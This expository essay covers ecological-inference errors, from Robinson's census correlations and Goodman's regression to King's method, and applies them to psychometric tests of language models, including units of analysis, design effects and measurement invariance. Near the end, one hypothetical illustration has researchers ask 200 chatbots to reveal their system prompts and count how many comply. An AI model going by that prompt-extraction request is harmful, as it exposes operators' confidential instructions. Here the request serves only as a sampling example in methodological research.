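# Level-of-analysis errors when population constructs are applied to single AI systems

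## Levels of analysis and the ecological fallacy

A level-of-analysis error occurs when someone treats a finding about groups as a finding about a single member, or a finding about members as a finding about the group. Sociologists, epidemiologists and psychologists have long studied such errors in research on voters, patients and nations. The same errors now arise with AI, because researchers often measure AI systems with instruments meant for human populations.

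The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on a few value dimensions, one of them running from collectivism to individualism. According to *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), his 24-question questionnaire serves to compare countries, and its respondents must be similar in gender, age, education and occupation and differ only in nationality. A chatbot has none of these attributes, so it cannot be part of a matched sample. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, gave the questionnaire to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, sums up the result as "high, uniform individualism" in all five languages tested. Readers will naturally conclude that ChatGPT is an individualist, and Cao and colleagues invite that reading by describing the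 questionnaire as a way to evaluate "an individual's cultural values and beliefs". But although ChatGPT's scores can be calculated, it is unclear what they measure.

The level of analysis of a claim is the kind of unit it concerns, such as one answer, one model, one person or one nation. A construct is a property, such as individualism or general ability, that researchers infer from measurements because they cannot observe it directly. Some constructs, called aggregate constructs, are defined only by group averages or differences among groups. Hofstede's individualism is an example. As the psychologist Smith (2002) points out in *Levels of Analysis in Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Hofstede surveyed 117,000 people but averaged their answers within 53 nations and regions, then analysed only those 53 cases.

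The remaining term, reference population, means the set of people, nations or models that gives a score its meaning. For example, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) takes a language model's average score on each part of a 50-item personality questionnaire, subtracts the human average and divides by the human standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). The human figures come from a public file of 1,015,341 response records, so a result of 2 means two standard deviations above the human average in this file. A different file would give the same model a different result.

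### Robinson's census study

The standard demonstration that levels can disagree is older than any of this. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, took up a habit of his colleagues. They wanted to know how persons behave, had figures only for areas, and correlated the areas instead. The 1930 US census let Robinson do both calculations for the same 97 million people aged ten and over. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation, and he obtained these:

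| Unit of analysis | Being Black and illiteracy | Foreign birth and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine census divisions | .946 | −.619 |
| States | .773 | −.526 |
| Persons | .203 | .118 |

(In 2011 Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data for foreign birth. The corrected state figure is about −.46, which leaves his point standing.)

In his counts, about 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people were illiterate. The gap is wide, but most people in both groups could read, so the correlation across persons is modest. Anyone who took the .946 as a fact about persons would believe that race almost determined whether someone could read. The error is worse for foreign birth, because even the direction is wrong. About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, yet the divisions with more immigrants had less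 illiteracy.

Robinson traced the disagreement to the information that each calculation uses. New England had 6,702,000 residents in the relevant age range, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. These totals give the two percentages, 1.1 and 3.6, used in the correlation across divisions. From the totals alone, the number of residents who were both Black and illiterate could be anywhere from zero to 76,000, while the census counted 4,000.

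He also stated the exact relation between the levels. Let *T* be the correlation across all persons, *W* the average correlation among persons within the same area, and *a* and *b* the degree to which each of the two properties clusters by area, from 0 to 1. The correlation across areas, *E*, is then

*E* = [*T* − *W* · √(1 − *a*²) · √(1 − *b*²)] ÷ (*a* · *b*)

For a positive *T*, *E* can equal *T* only if *W* is at least as large as *T*, and Robinson thought real data hardly ever came near the required values. The formula also explains why the rows for states and divisions differ. Merging states into larger divisions weakens the clustering, so *a* and *b* shrink and *E* usually grows. For the same 97 million people, *E* is .773 when they are grouped by state and .946 when they are grouped by division.

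Robinson reported the reversed sign for the foreign-born without explaining it. The sign reversed because immigrants settled mostly in states where the native-born could read, and few went to the South, where native illiteracy was highest. In a hypothetical example, 10% of immigrants are illiterate in both the North and the South. In the North, immigrants make up 20% of the population and 1% of natives are illiterate, so the overall illiteracy rate is 2.8%. In the South, immigrants make up 2% of the population and 6% of natives are illiterate, so the overall rate is about 6.1%. Immigrants are more likely than natives to be illiterate in both regions, but the region with the larger share of immigrants has the lower illiteracy rate.

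Robinson's formula supports this. *E* can be negative while *T* is positive only if *W* is larger than *T*, so foreign birth and illiteracy must have been more strongly correlated within the divisions than in the country as a whole. This second example of Robinson's contradicts his claim that correlations within areas are "certainly not larger" than those in the whole population.

The figures for individuals were also incomplete. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the 1930 census with a statistical model that includes both individuals and states. The states' racial and immigrant make-up could not explain why their illiteracy rates differed. Jim Crow education laws, which segregated schools, strongly affected illiteracy, especially among Black people. An analyst who looked only at individuals would have missed these laws because they are properties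 of states, not residents.

### The ecological fallacy and its neighbours

Robinson did not use the phrase "ecological fallacy". Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer trace the name to Selvin in 1958 and the idea at least to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike (quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, 2011). The fallacy is to infer something about individuals from a relation among groups without further justification. Group data do support conclusions about members under certain conditions, but *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) gives a case where they do not. Countries where people smoke more cigarettes tend to have higher life expectancy because they are mostly rich and have good hospitals, even though smoking shortens smokers' lives.

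The lower level can also be a single person on different occasions. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, use the example of typing. Across people, fast typists make fewer mistakes because they are practised, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. A survey that tests everybody once measures differences among typists (between-unit variation) but not changes in one typist from one occasion to the next (within-unit variation), so it can't show how a given typist responds to haste.

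The atomistic fallacy is the reverse error of drawing a conclusion about groups from a relation among individuals, again without further justification. Smith reports that in Hong Kong, workers with more collectivist values were more satisfied with their jobs. Across nations, however, job satisfaction is higher in individualist ones, so it would be wrong to infer from the Hong Kong result that collectivist nations have more satisfied workforces. Smith attributes the national difference to individualist nations being rich and paying well. Within one city, pay varies much less and getting on with colleagues matters more.

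Simpson's paradox is a reversal that appears when an analyst pools subgroups, and it requires no change of unit. In Charpentier's invented example, 60% of hospital A's patients in poor health die, as do 20% of the rest. At hospital B, the rates are 70% and 30%. Hospital A does better with both kinds of patient, but its overall death rate is 50%, compared with 40% at hospital B, because three quarters of A's patients arrive in poor health and only a quarter of B's do. Every figure here is a death rate among patients, and anyone who has the patients' records can find the reversal. An analyst who has only regional percentages lacks the individual records needed to check for one. The causes can be similar, though, since uneven settlement produced the reversal in Robinson's data just as uneven admissions do here.

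The fallacy of division ascribes a property of a whole to its parts, and it requires no statistics. For example, a jury that splits six to six is evenly divided, but that does not mean any juror is. It helps to distinguish this error from the ecological fallacy, though some writers treat them as the same. Someone who calls one American an individualist because the United States scores high on individualism commits the fallacy of division. The ecological fallacy is to assume that a relation between two properties holds across individuals because it holds across groups, as when someone concludes that rich Americans are more individualist than poor ones because rich nations are more individualist than poor nations.

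### Constructs across levels and populations

The properties discussed so far are easy to identify. A person either can read or cannot, and a state's illiteracy rate is the share of its people who cannot. Psychological constructs are harder to identify because the same word may refer to different things at different levels.

Isomorphism across levels means that a construct has the same structure and meaning at two levels. Smith describes a failure of isomorphism in the findings of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who asked people in more than 60 nations to rate values as guiding principles in their lives. People who prize authority tend not to prize humility, but nations where people on average endorse authority strongly also endorse humility. Smith interprets this as a sign that some cultures have interlocking roles, with people who command and people who defer. A scale that added the two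 values together could describe nations sensibly but would make little sense for a person. Isomorphism sometimes holds, or comes close. Smith cites a study of the United States, Israel and China in which people with collectivist values slacked off less in group work, and the effect was also strongest in the more collectivist cultures. He concludes only that there is "no logical reason" to expect a match, so researchers have to check.

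Measurement invariance concerns populations, not levels. It is the condition that a test relates to the underlying construct in the same way in every population that a researcher compares. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set it out with a simple model of a questionnaire item:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

An item's loading expresses how closely answers to it follow the trait. The strict definition of measurement invariance, which comes from the statistician William Meredith, requires that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever population they come from. Weaker versions require only equal loadings. Suppose an item asks how often people go out with colleagues. If employers in one country expect attendance, answers there will reflect sociability poorly, and equal scores in that country and another will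 not mean equally sociable people.

Sühr and colleagues regard invariance as necessary for any valid comparison between populations, including one between humans and language models. *From Prompts to Constructs*, a 2025 framework for psychological research on language models, illustrates how invariance could fail with a case in which a model's answers to the Big Five Inventory, a personality test with five dimensions, form three or seven clusters. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* makes only descriptive comparisons with the human file and expressly does not assume invariance, so a model's score gives its place on the human scale without establishing why it falls there.

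### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing by many people, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They then train it further on sample replies to instructions and on human annotators' judgments about which replies are better. This later training rewards what annotators find helpful or socially desirable, and, as *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) notes, it does not require the spread of a model's answers to match the spread in a human population. To reply, the program draws one piece of text from its probabilities, appends it, and repeats. At a temperature setting of 0, it always takes the most probable piece, and at higher settings it picks less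 probable ones more often. The program has no access to earlier conversation unless the request includes it, and an operator can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the request.

These settings affect what a score describes. Jeripity Venkata tested three models at temperature 0 with no system prompt, so each question had, in principle, one fixed reply. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six models at temperature 2 and treated 20 completed questionnaires from one model as a population. They also changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" so that the models would answer. The 20 questionnaires therefore came from one set of weights, and the answers describe an average person rather than the model. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the same model may also show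 different personality traits under different system instructions or on different topics.

### Three faults

Applying a group measure to a single case can go wrong in three ways, and each requires a different kind of evidence to detect.

A relation fault occurs when two properties are correlated among groups but not among their members. Robinson's figures on literacy and foreign birth are the standard example. Both are properties of individuals, so data on individuals will reveal the fault.

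With a construct fault, the property itself has no counterpart at the lower level, so more data on its supposed relations will not help. Hamaker and Hoekstra describe a case from personality research. The Big Five dimensions emerge when researchers compare many people at a single point in time. When Hamaker and her co-workers analysed each person's daily diaries separately, most people showed fewer than five dimensions, and the dimensions differed from person to person. The five-part structure describes differences among people and need not exist within any of them.

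A membership fault occurs when the thing measured does not belong to the reference population. Sühr and colleagues imagine a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Even a sound construct and a well-tested relation do not help here, because both were established on other subjects.

ChatGPT's individualism score is open to all three objections. ChatGPT is neither a nation nor a citizen of one, so it lies outside Hofstede's reference population. Hofstede defines individualism by differences among national averages, and nobody has shown that a single respondent can have it. Whatever correlates with individualism among nations may not correlate with a high score in a chatbot. For instance, the models in Jeripity Venkata's study gave markedly individualist advice about marriage and women's careers, but were more deferential than local survey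 answers would predict when a user wanted to challenge a manager. The manager result carries limited weight because it comes from one dilemma out of ten and other language models acted as judges. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) has broader evidence on other human tests. Scores for sexism, racism and moral purity had weak positive or negative correlations with what the models did in practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the models that behaved worst received the lowest scores.

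Fixing one fault can leave the others in place. Suppose a researcher tested several hundred models and found that their answers formed a stable dimension resembling individualism, which also predicted the advice they gave. The researcher would then have a usable scale for models, but its reference population would be those models, so a high score would no longer place a chatbot next to the United States.

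## When group data support a conclusion about individuals

Some conclusions about individuals follow from group data with certainty. If everyone in a precinct voted, then every Black resident and every white resident voted. Few precincts are that uniform. For the others, an analyst can either accept a range of possible answers or add an assumption about how people came to be in their groups, in which case the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption.

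### Between groups and within them

The relation that Robinson stated between his correlations also shows when a correlation among groups is a good guide to the correlation among persons. Rearranged, it reads

*T* = *a* · *b* · *E* + √(1 − *a*²) · √(1 − *b*²) · *W*

As before, *T*, *E* and *W* are the correlations across all persons, across groups and within groups. The squares *a*² and *b*² are the shares of each variable's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that lie between groups. The between-group and within-group parts add up to the total because each person's score is their group's mean plus a personal deviation, and the deviations average zero in every group. R Documentation's manual page for *waba* describes the within-group part as the correlation that remains after subtracting the group means from both variables.

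Suppose the groups are schools and the variables are hours of private tutoring and exam marks. Schools whose pupils get more tutoring have better marks, since both go with family wealth, and *E* is 0.9. Within each school, however, it is mostly the struggling pupils who get tutors, and *W* is −0.5. If one tenth of each variable's variance lies between schools, then *a* · *b* is 0.1, the weight on *W* is 0.9, and

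*T* = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.09 − 0.45 = −0.36

Across all pupils, more tutoring goes with lower marks, although the school averages show an almost perfect relation in the opposite direction.

The between-group and within-group correlations are independent, as R Documentation's *An example of the distinction between within group and between group correlations* notes, so a researcher cannot work out *W* from *E*. If *E* is 0.9 and a tenth of the variance lies between schools, the researcher can conclude only that *T* is between −0.81 and 0.99. If nine tenths of the variance lies between schools, the same *E* puts *T* between 0.71 and 0.91, whatever the value of *W*. A correlation among groups is therefore a safe guide to individuals when the members of each group are nearly alike on both variables.

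Group percentages are enough to check this for a yes-or-no property such as literacy, but a score such as an exam mark requires at least some individual data, because a school's average does not show how much its students' marks vary.

### The accounting identity and Goodman's regression

Researchers often want a simpler figure than a correlation, such as the share of Black voters who supported a candidate. Political scientists call estimating such figures from group totals ecological inference. It matters in American courts because plaintiffs under the Voting Rights Act must show that members of a minority vote alike and differently from other voters, but individual ballots are secret.

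Let *x* be the Black share of a precinct's residents of voting age and *y* the share of all these residents who voted. Let *p* be turnout among the Black residents and *q* turnout among the rest. Then

*y* = *x* · *p* + (1 − *x*) · *q*

King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, calls this an accounting identity because it is true by definition in every precinct. The analyst knows *x* and *y* and wants *p* and *q*, so each precinct supplies one equation with two unknowns. Adding precincts does not help by itself, because each one brings two new unknowns.

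The statistician Leo Goodman proposed a way round this in 1953. If *p* and *q* are the same in every precinct, there are only two unknowns, and the precincts lie on a straight line when plotted by *x* and *y*. The analyst fits the line and extends it to an imaginary precinct where everyone is Black, which gives *p*, and to one where nobody is, which gives *q*. For example, if turnout is 56% where a fifth of the residents are Black and 50% where half of them are, Goodman's regression extends the line through those points and estimates turnout at 40% for Black residents and 60% for everyone else.

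The same totals would arise if race made no difference and the voting rate was 56% throughout the first precinct and 50% throughout the second. This assumption is known as the neighborhood model. *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 2009, a reprint of a 1998 review) illustrates it with a precinct of 100 Hispanic and 400 other registered voters in which a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. The model assigns 18 of those votes to the Hispanic voters because they make up a fifth of the precinct's registered voters.

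The choice between the two assumptions can decide a lawsuit. In a case against Los Angeles County that came to trial in 1989, Freedman, Klein and Everett, who were consultants for the county's lawyers, found that the neighborhood model fitted the data better than Goodman's regression and led to quite different conclusions about voting. Grenness (2012), in *Hofstede Revisited*, thinks the neighborhood model intuitively suits nations better, because cross-cultural researchers suppose that behaviour depends on where people live rather than on their demographic group. That supposition may be right, but national averages cannot confirm it.

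Goodman advised against using his regression where its assumption failed, but many later users ignored the advice. King, a consultant to the state of Ohio in a 1994 redistricting case, reports that the other side's expert witness used a version of the regression, which the Supreme Court had accepted for such cases in 1986. The witness estimated the Democratic share of the Black vote in one district at 109.63%, and 13 of his 23 estimates were above 100%. Those estimates were clearly wrong, but nobody could tell whether his estimate of 99% for another district was correct.

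### When the composition of a group matters

Goodman's assumption is stricter than it has to be. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, prove that turnout may vary from precinct to precinct as long as it does not, on average, depend on the precinct's composition or size. With *n* for the number of residents, the condition is

mean of *p*, given *x* and *n* = mean of *p*

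and likewise for *q*. It would hold if people were assigned to precincts at random, and Kuriwaki and McCartan compare it to the assumption that lets a medical trial attribute a difference between patients to the treatment. People choose where to live, however, and their choices often have something to do with their politics.

The 1968 presidential election shows what happens when the condition fails. George Wallace ran as a segregationist and won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. In South Carolina, he did worse in counties with more Black residents, and a line fitted to the county results correctly suggests that Black voters rejected him. In North Carolina, he did better in such counties, so the same method suggests that Black voters were his strongest supporters. A survey at the time found that 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederacy reported voting for him.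 The North Carolina line slopes the wrong way because white voters there supported Wallace most heavily where they had many Black neighbours, which means that *q* in the identity rose with *x*. An analyst could not have known from the South Carolina figures alone that the line was safe to use there.

A weaker version of the condition allows for covariates, meaning other known features of each place, such as its income or distance from a city. Among places with the same covariates *z*, the group's average outcome must not depend on composition or size:

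mean of *p*, given *z*, *x* and *n* = mean of *p*, given *z*

If this holds, the analyst can fit a regression in which *p* and *q* can each vary separately with the covariates. The analyst then predicts, for every place, what the outcome would be if only members of one group lived there and the covariates stayed the same. The estimate for the group is the average of these predictions, weighted by the number of group members in each place.

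The condition can't be tested with the group data alone, since an unrecorded covariate may always be affecting the results. A covariate that makes the condition plausible may also remove the variation needed to estimate the relationship. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Among counties with a similar history of slavery, white support for Wallace might well be unrelated to the number of Black residents. But those counties also have similar numbers of Black residents, so there is almost no variation in composition with which to fit a line.

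### Bounds that need no assumption

Also in 1953, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that the identity restricts the answer even if the analyst assumes nothing about people's behaviour. Suppose 60% of a group are X and 80% of the group do Y. Then 20% do not do Y. Even if all of those are X, the remaining 40 of every 60 X do Y, which is 67%. At the other extreme, all the X do Y. The true share is therefore between 67% and 100%. In general,

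lowest possible *p* = the larger of 0 and (*y* − (1 − *x*)) ÷ *x*

highest possible *p* = the smaller of 1 and *y* ÷ *x*

Each unknown also determines the other. If only 67% of the X do Y, all of the others do, and if all the X do Y, exactly half of the others do.

The width of the bounds depends on a precinct's demographic makeup and turnout. King describes a Pennsylvania precinct that was 88% Hispanic and had a turnout of 19%. Hispanic turnout there must have been between about 7% and 21%, a range narrow enough to be useful. In an Ohio precinct with 221 Black and 484 white residents of voting age, 222 people voted. The voters could all have been white, or they could have included all 221 Black residents, so Black turnout could be anything from zero to 100%. White turnout, however, cannot have been above 46%.

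The bounds also describe a share of the group, so they seldom show what any one person does. Even if at least 67% of the X do Y, a particular X may not. The bounds can still expose a bad assumption. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that if an estimate based on data from many places falls outside the bounds, the assumption it relies on has probably failed.

### King's method and the dispute over it

King's 1997 book combined the bounds with a regression. In each precinct, the identity confines *p* and *q* to a line of possible pairs. King assumed that the true pairs in all precincts come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 1. He estimated this distribution from all the lines together and used it to find the most likely part of each precinct's line. The method therefore gives an estimate for every precinct that always falls within the bounds. King reported accurate results on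 several datasets where the individual figures were known. He presented the method as a solution that "works in practice", although he granted that no method would be precisely accurate every time.

Freedman and his co-authors tried King's method on other data with known answers. Its estimates were far from the truth and no better than those from Goodman's regression, while the neighborhood model did best. King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999) that they had raised interesting issues but also misrepresented some things. They answered in *Rejoinder to King* that the method works if its assumptions hold, and that King's diagnostic checks did not distinguish the datasets where it worked from those where it failed.

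Kuriwaki and McCartan's later analysis supports the critics on the main point by showing that the basic version of King's model requires the same independence from composition as Goodman's regression. Cutting the distribution off at 0 and 1 often makes the estimates more precise, but it does not help in a case like North Carolina in 1968. King's book also includes extensions that let the rates vary with covariates, but like any other method, these need the right covariates. King later returned to bounds. In *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2020) allow *p* and *q* to change linearly with composition. They therefore derive a range rather than a single estimate, and intend it to improve on Duncan and Davis's. They also assembled 8,430 datasets with known answers, whereas earlier researchers had about a dozen.

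### How large the errors are

Kuriwaki and McCartan compared several methods on the public voter file of North Carolina, which lists the race and registered party of 5.1 million people. They added the records up to 2,465 precincts, estimated each racial group's party registration from the precinct totals, and looked up the true figures. The covariates were education, income, age, population density and distance from a city or university. For the share of each group registered as Democrats, the results were:

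| Group | True share | Goodman's regression | King's method | Regression with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.5% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.6% |
| Black | 73.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Hispanic | 33.2% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 28.7% |

All three methods overestimate the difference between Black and white voters. The true gap is 54 points, and the estimates are 67, 72 and 67. Adding covariates barely improved on Goodman's regression here, though it helped greatly with Hispanic voters. No precinct was more than 27% Hispanic, so without covariates the estimate for that group depends on extending a line far beyond the data, and two standard methods gave estimates 78 points apart.

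The error runs in this direction because Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on where the regression line ends. In *Bias in Ecological Regression*, Ansolabehere and Rivers showed algebraically that the regression tends to overstate polarization when a group votes more cohesively where its members are concentrated and polarization is higher in the more homogeneous areas.

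Kuriwaki and McCartan's other test concerned ticket splitting, voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's House candidate. They obtained the true rates from anonymous ballot records for 63 congressional districts in 2020. In the full set of records, about 5% of those who chose a major-party presidential candidate split their ticket. All the methods tended to underestimate ticket splitting, several of them typically by two or three percentage points. In one Wisconsin district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican for the House. The estimates from the regression line were 9% for Biden voters and 102% for Trump voters. Party supporters split their tickets least in precincts that their party dominates, and again those precincts have the most influence on the estimate.

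In these tests, ecological inference was better at identifying which of two very different groups was more Democratic than at measuring the difference between them. Kuriwaki and McCartan find it hard to think of a missing covariate strong enough to erase the Black-white gap in North Carolina registration, but they don't have that confidence about the Wallace example. When they extended it to eleven southern states and included covariates for state, farming, education and income, the estimate still put Black support for Wallace about ten points above white support.

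### When the individual is an AI model

If an analyst knows only a group's average, that average is the best guess for a member drawn at random, in the sense that no other single number has a smaller squared error on average. It may still be a poor guess. If a tenth of the variance in some attitude lies between nations, knowing a person's nation reduces the typical error by only about 5%. But the errors have a known size, and they balance out over many draws.

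This justification is missing when the individual is a language model, because nobody drew the model from the group. By the accounting identity, a precinct's total is the sum of what its residents did, so it limits what any of them can have done. A chatbot's answers are not part of the total for American survey respondents, so that total places no limit on them. Even the Duncan–Davis bounds, which require no assumption about behaviour, fail here. If every American answered yes to a question, any given American must have answered yes, but the chatbot could still answer no. Covariates do not solve this problem, because they allow comparisons among places whose residents are in the data, and none of those residents are chatbots.

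A researcher who wants to apply a group finding to a model therefore needs a justification like the one random drawing provides for people. The researcher can make models the population from the start, by listing a set of models and sampling from it, or show that the model resembles members of the human group in the relevant respect. Having learned from text that members of the group wrote is a good reason to test a model for this resemblance, but it is not enough to show it, because the model also learned from text by many other people and its developer then changed its answers through further training.

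Such a test could use questions whose answers from the group are already known. The researcher would predict the model's answers from the group's averages, count the correct predictions, and repeat this with the averages of other groups. If American averages predicted a chatbot's answers no better than Brazilian ones did, the researcher would have no grounds for calling the chatbot American in its attitudes. If American averages did predict better, the researcher could extend the finding to further questions of the same kind, but success with questions about family life would not justify predicting how the model handles a request for legal advice.

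The property must also mean the same thing for the group and for the model. Grenness cites a warning by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh that a group-level variable and the individual variable with the same name often measure different things. In Grenness's example, "democratic" describes a country's form of government but a manager's way of leading, and a company in a democratic country may well have an autocratic manager. He adds that a guess about individual Norwegian managers based on Norway's national score may be correct, but the reasoning would still be invalid. Some properties are simple enough to avoid this problem. For example, "answers yes to this question" has a plain meaning for a person and for a model, and the group counterpart is the percentage who answer yes. Even then, a person and a model that both answer yes may not be expressing the same attitude.

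A conclusion about attitudes therefore requires the test to be equivalent, which is again the requirement of measurement invariance. That requirement is clearly not met when researchers reword a question to get an answer, as Luther and Brown did when they asked models how the average person feels. Even identical wording does not guarantee equivalence. An employee who says she is satisfied with her pay is reporting on her own life, but a chatbot that gives the same reply has no pay to report on.

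These requirements are easiest to meet for a modest claim about models alone. Suppose a researcher draws 200 chatbots at random from a public catalogue of 2,000 and asks each, in the same words, to reveal its system prompt. If 180 comply, 90% is a fair estimate of the chance that another chatbot drawn from the catalogue would comply with the same request. The estimate doesn't apply to a chatbot released a year later unless someone shows that it handles such requests similarly to those in the catalogue.

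## Whether a language model is one respondent or many

In the catalogue example, each chatbot counted as one case. Most studies of language models are less clear about what they count. A researcher who gives one model the same questionnaire a hundred times gets a table of a hundred rows, and statistical software will treat each row as a separate respondent unless the researcher specifies otherwise. The conclusions the table can support depend on whether the rows represent a hundred respondents or repeated answers from one.

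### Candidate units

The narrowest unit that could count as a respondent is a single sampled answer. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients and coded the models' answers. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated measures, on 6,275 coded responses. One dimension separated emotional from technical language. It describes differences between answers, not simply differences between models, because some of the answers came from different models and others from the same model under different instructions.

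The weights are at the other end, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The model as people use it, with a system prompt and other instructions, lies between the two. The therapy study shows how much these instructions matter. The models' answers to a seven-question anxiety screen fell in the moderate or severe human range in 80% of sessions when the therapist was warm and 96% when the therapist followed cognitive therapy, but in none when the therapist was neutral or kept a firm professional boundary. These scores contradict each other if the unit is the weights alone, but they need not agree if the unit is the weights together with the instructions, because they then measure different things.

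A researcher can also count each persona as a respondent. A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a described person, so one set of weights can supply as many respondents as the researcher has descriptions. A researcher can instead treat a panel of models as the sample and count each model as one respondent.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4 is an individual whose answers to the same prompt vary somewhat, or a population from which each answer draws a different individual. They found that researchers had not settled the question, and they tried both views themselves. They cite Binz and Schulz, who studied GPT-3 with methods from cognitive psychology, as an example of the first view, and Santurkar and co-workers, who compared language models with opinion polls, as an example of the second.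 Personality researchers who use personas also lean toward the second view, as did Luther and Brown when they called 20 questionnaires from one model a population.

Whether to treat a language model as one respondent or many usually depends on the claim being made, and nothing in the weights settles it. A hospital that wants to know how its configured chatbot will treat patients needs evidence about that configuration. Someone who claims that language models are agreeable needs evidence from many models, and no number of answers from one model can substitute for it.

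### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred respondents

Answers from a hundred people differ largely because the people differ, whereas answers from a hundred runs of one model differ because the program draws words at random, or sometimes because of how the server groups requests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. After the company changed the software so that results no longer depended on this grouping, all 1,000 texts were identical. The variation came from the software, so it would be a mistake to count the 80 texts as 80 respondents.

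Survey statisticians have a standard correction for answers that come in clusters, such as several members of one household. Leslie Kish defined the design effect as

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of answers from each cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, answers from the same cluster are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, they are identical. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

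Suppose the clusters are models, the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.9, and a researcher takes 100 answers from one model. The design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 99 = 90.1, so the effective sample size is 100 ÷ 90.1, or about 1.1. With 1,000 answers it would still be about 1.1, because it cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ for a single model. Taking 100 answers from each of 20 models would raise it to about 22. A researcher with only one model cannot estimate ρ, because that requires comparing at least two models.

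A hundred runs of the same prompt on one model count as a hundred observations of how often that model gives a particular answer to that prompt. The correction for clustering matters when the claim extends beyond the cluster, and what counts as a cluster depends on the claim. If the claim is about how one model handles a whole class of questions, each question is a cluster.

Didenko and his co-workers gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, to place the models on two value dimensions. Most models answered each scenario 30 times, giving 6,750 answers per model. At temperature 0 the repeated answers nearly always agreed, with a median ρ of 0.985, and the median effective sample size was 227. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. They therefore averaged the runs for each scenario, analysed the scenarios,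 and reported the agreement among runs separately. On this evidence, a researcher with a fixed budget learns far more from new questions than from more repetitions.

When a claim is about models in general, each model is one cluster, and the usual statistical corrections need about 50 clusters to work properly. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. The 20 models studied were also not a random sample. Two of them, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, chose identically on all 214 scenarios for which they gave usable answers, so the panel really contained 19 systems. Models that share training data or descend from a common ancestor may duplicate one another less obviously, so the number of model names may overstate the number of independent systems.

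### Models as a population of their own

Despite these difficulties, there is a good case for treating models as the population, as in the catalogue example, because researchers then don't have to treat a chatbot as a member of a human sample. This requires the differences between models to be larger than the variation within each model.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports that two runs of one model were much more alike than runs of two different models. The study gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The researchers could tell from a set of answers which model had produced it, and the models differed on 19 of 20 dimensions. Brand names were a poor guide to these differences. Two Claude models had nearly the same profile, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were clearly distinct.

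Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, seem to contradict this. In their tests, models' personality scores fluctuated more from one occasion to the next than people's did, and rewording the items changed the answers. They conclude that a model's personality is "distributed" and depends on the input. But they compared a model's fluctuations with those of people, whereas the other study compared them with the differences among models, under standard instructions. A model's scores can therefore fluctuate more than a person's while the model remains easy to pick out among nine models.

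It is less clear what the models stably differ in. Many questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, such as "I am quiet" in a scale for extraversion, and a person who agrees with these will usually disagree with "I am talkative". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined 56 models on 29 instruments. Among people, average agreement with the ordinary items correlated with average agreement with the reversed ones at between −0.69 and −0.82. Among models, according to the summary by Didenko and colleagues, the correlation was between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with the ordinary items also agreed more with the reversed ones. Response bias explained 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. The result hardly changed when the researchers kept only reversed items without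 a negation, so trouble with the word "not" does not explain it.

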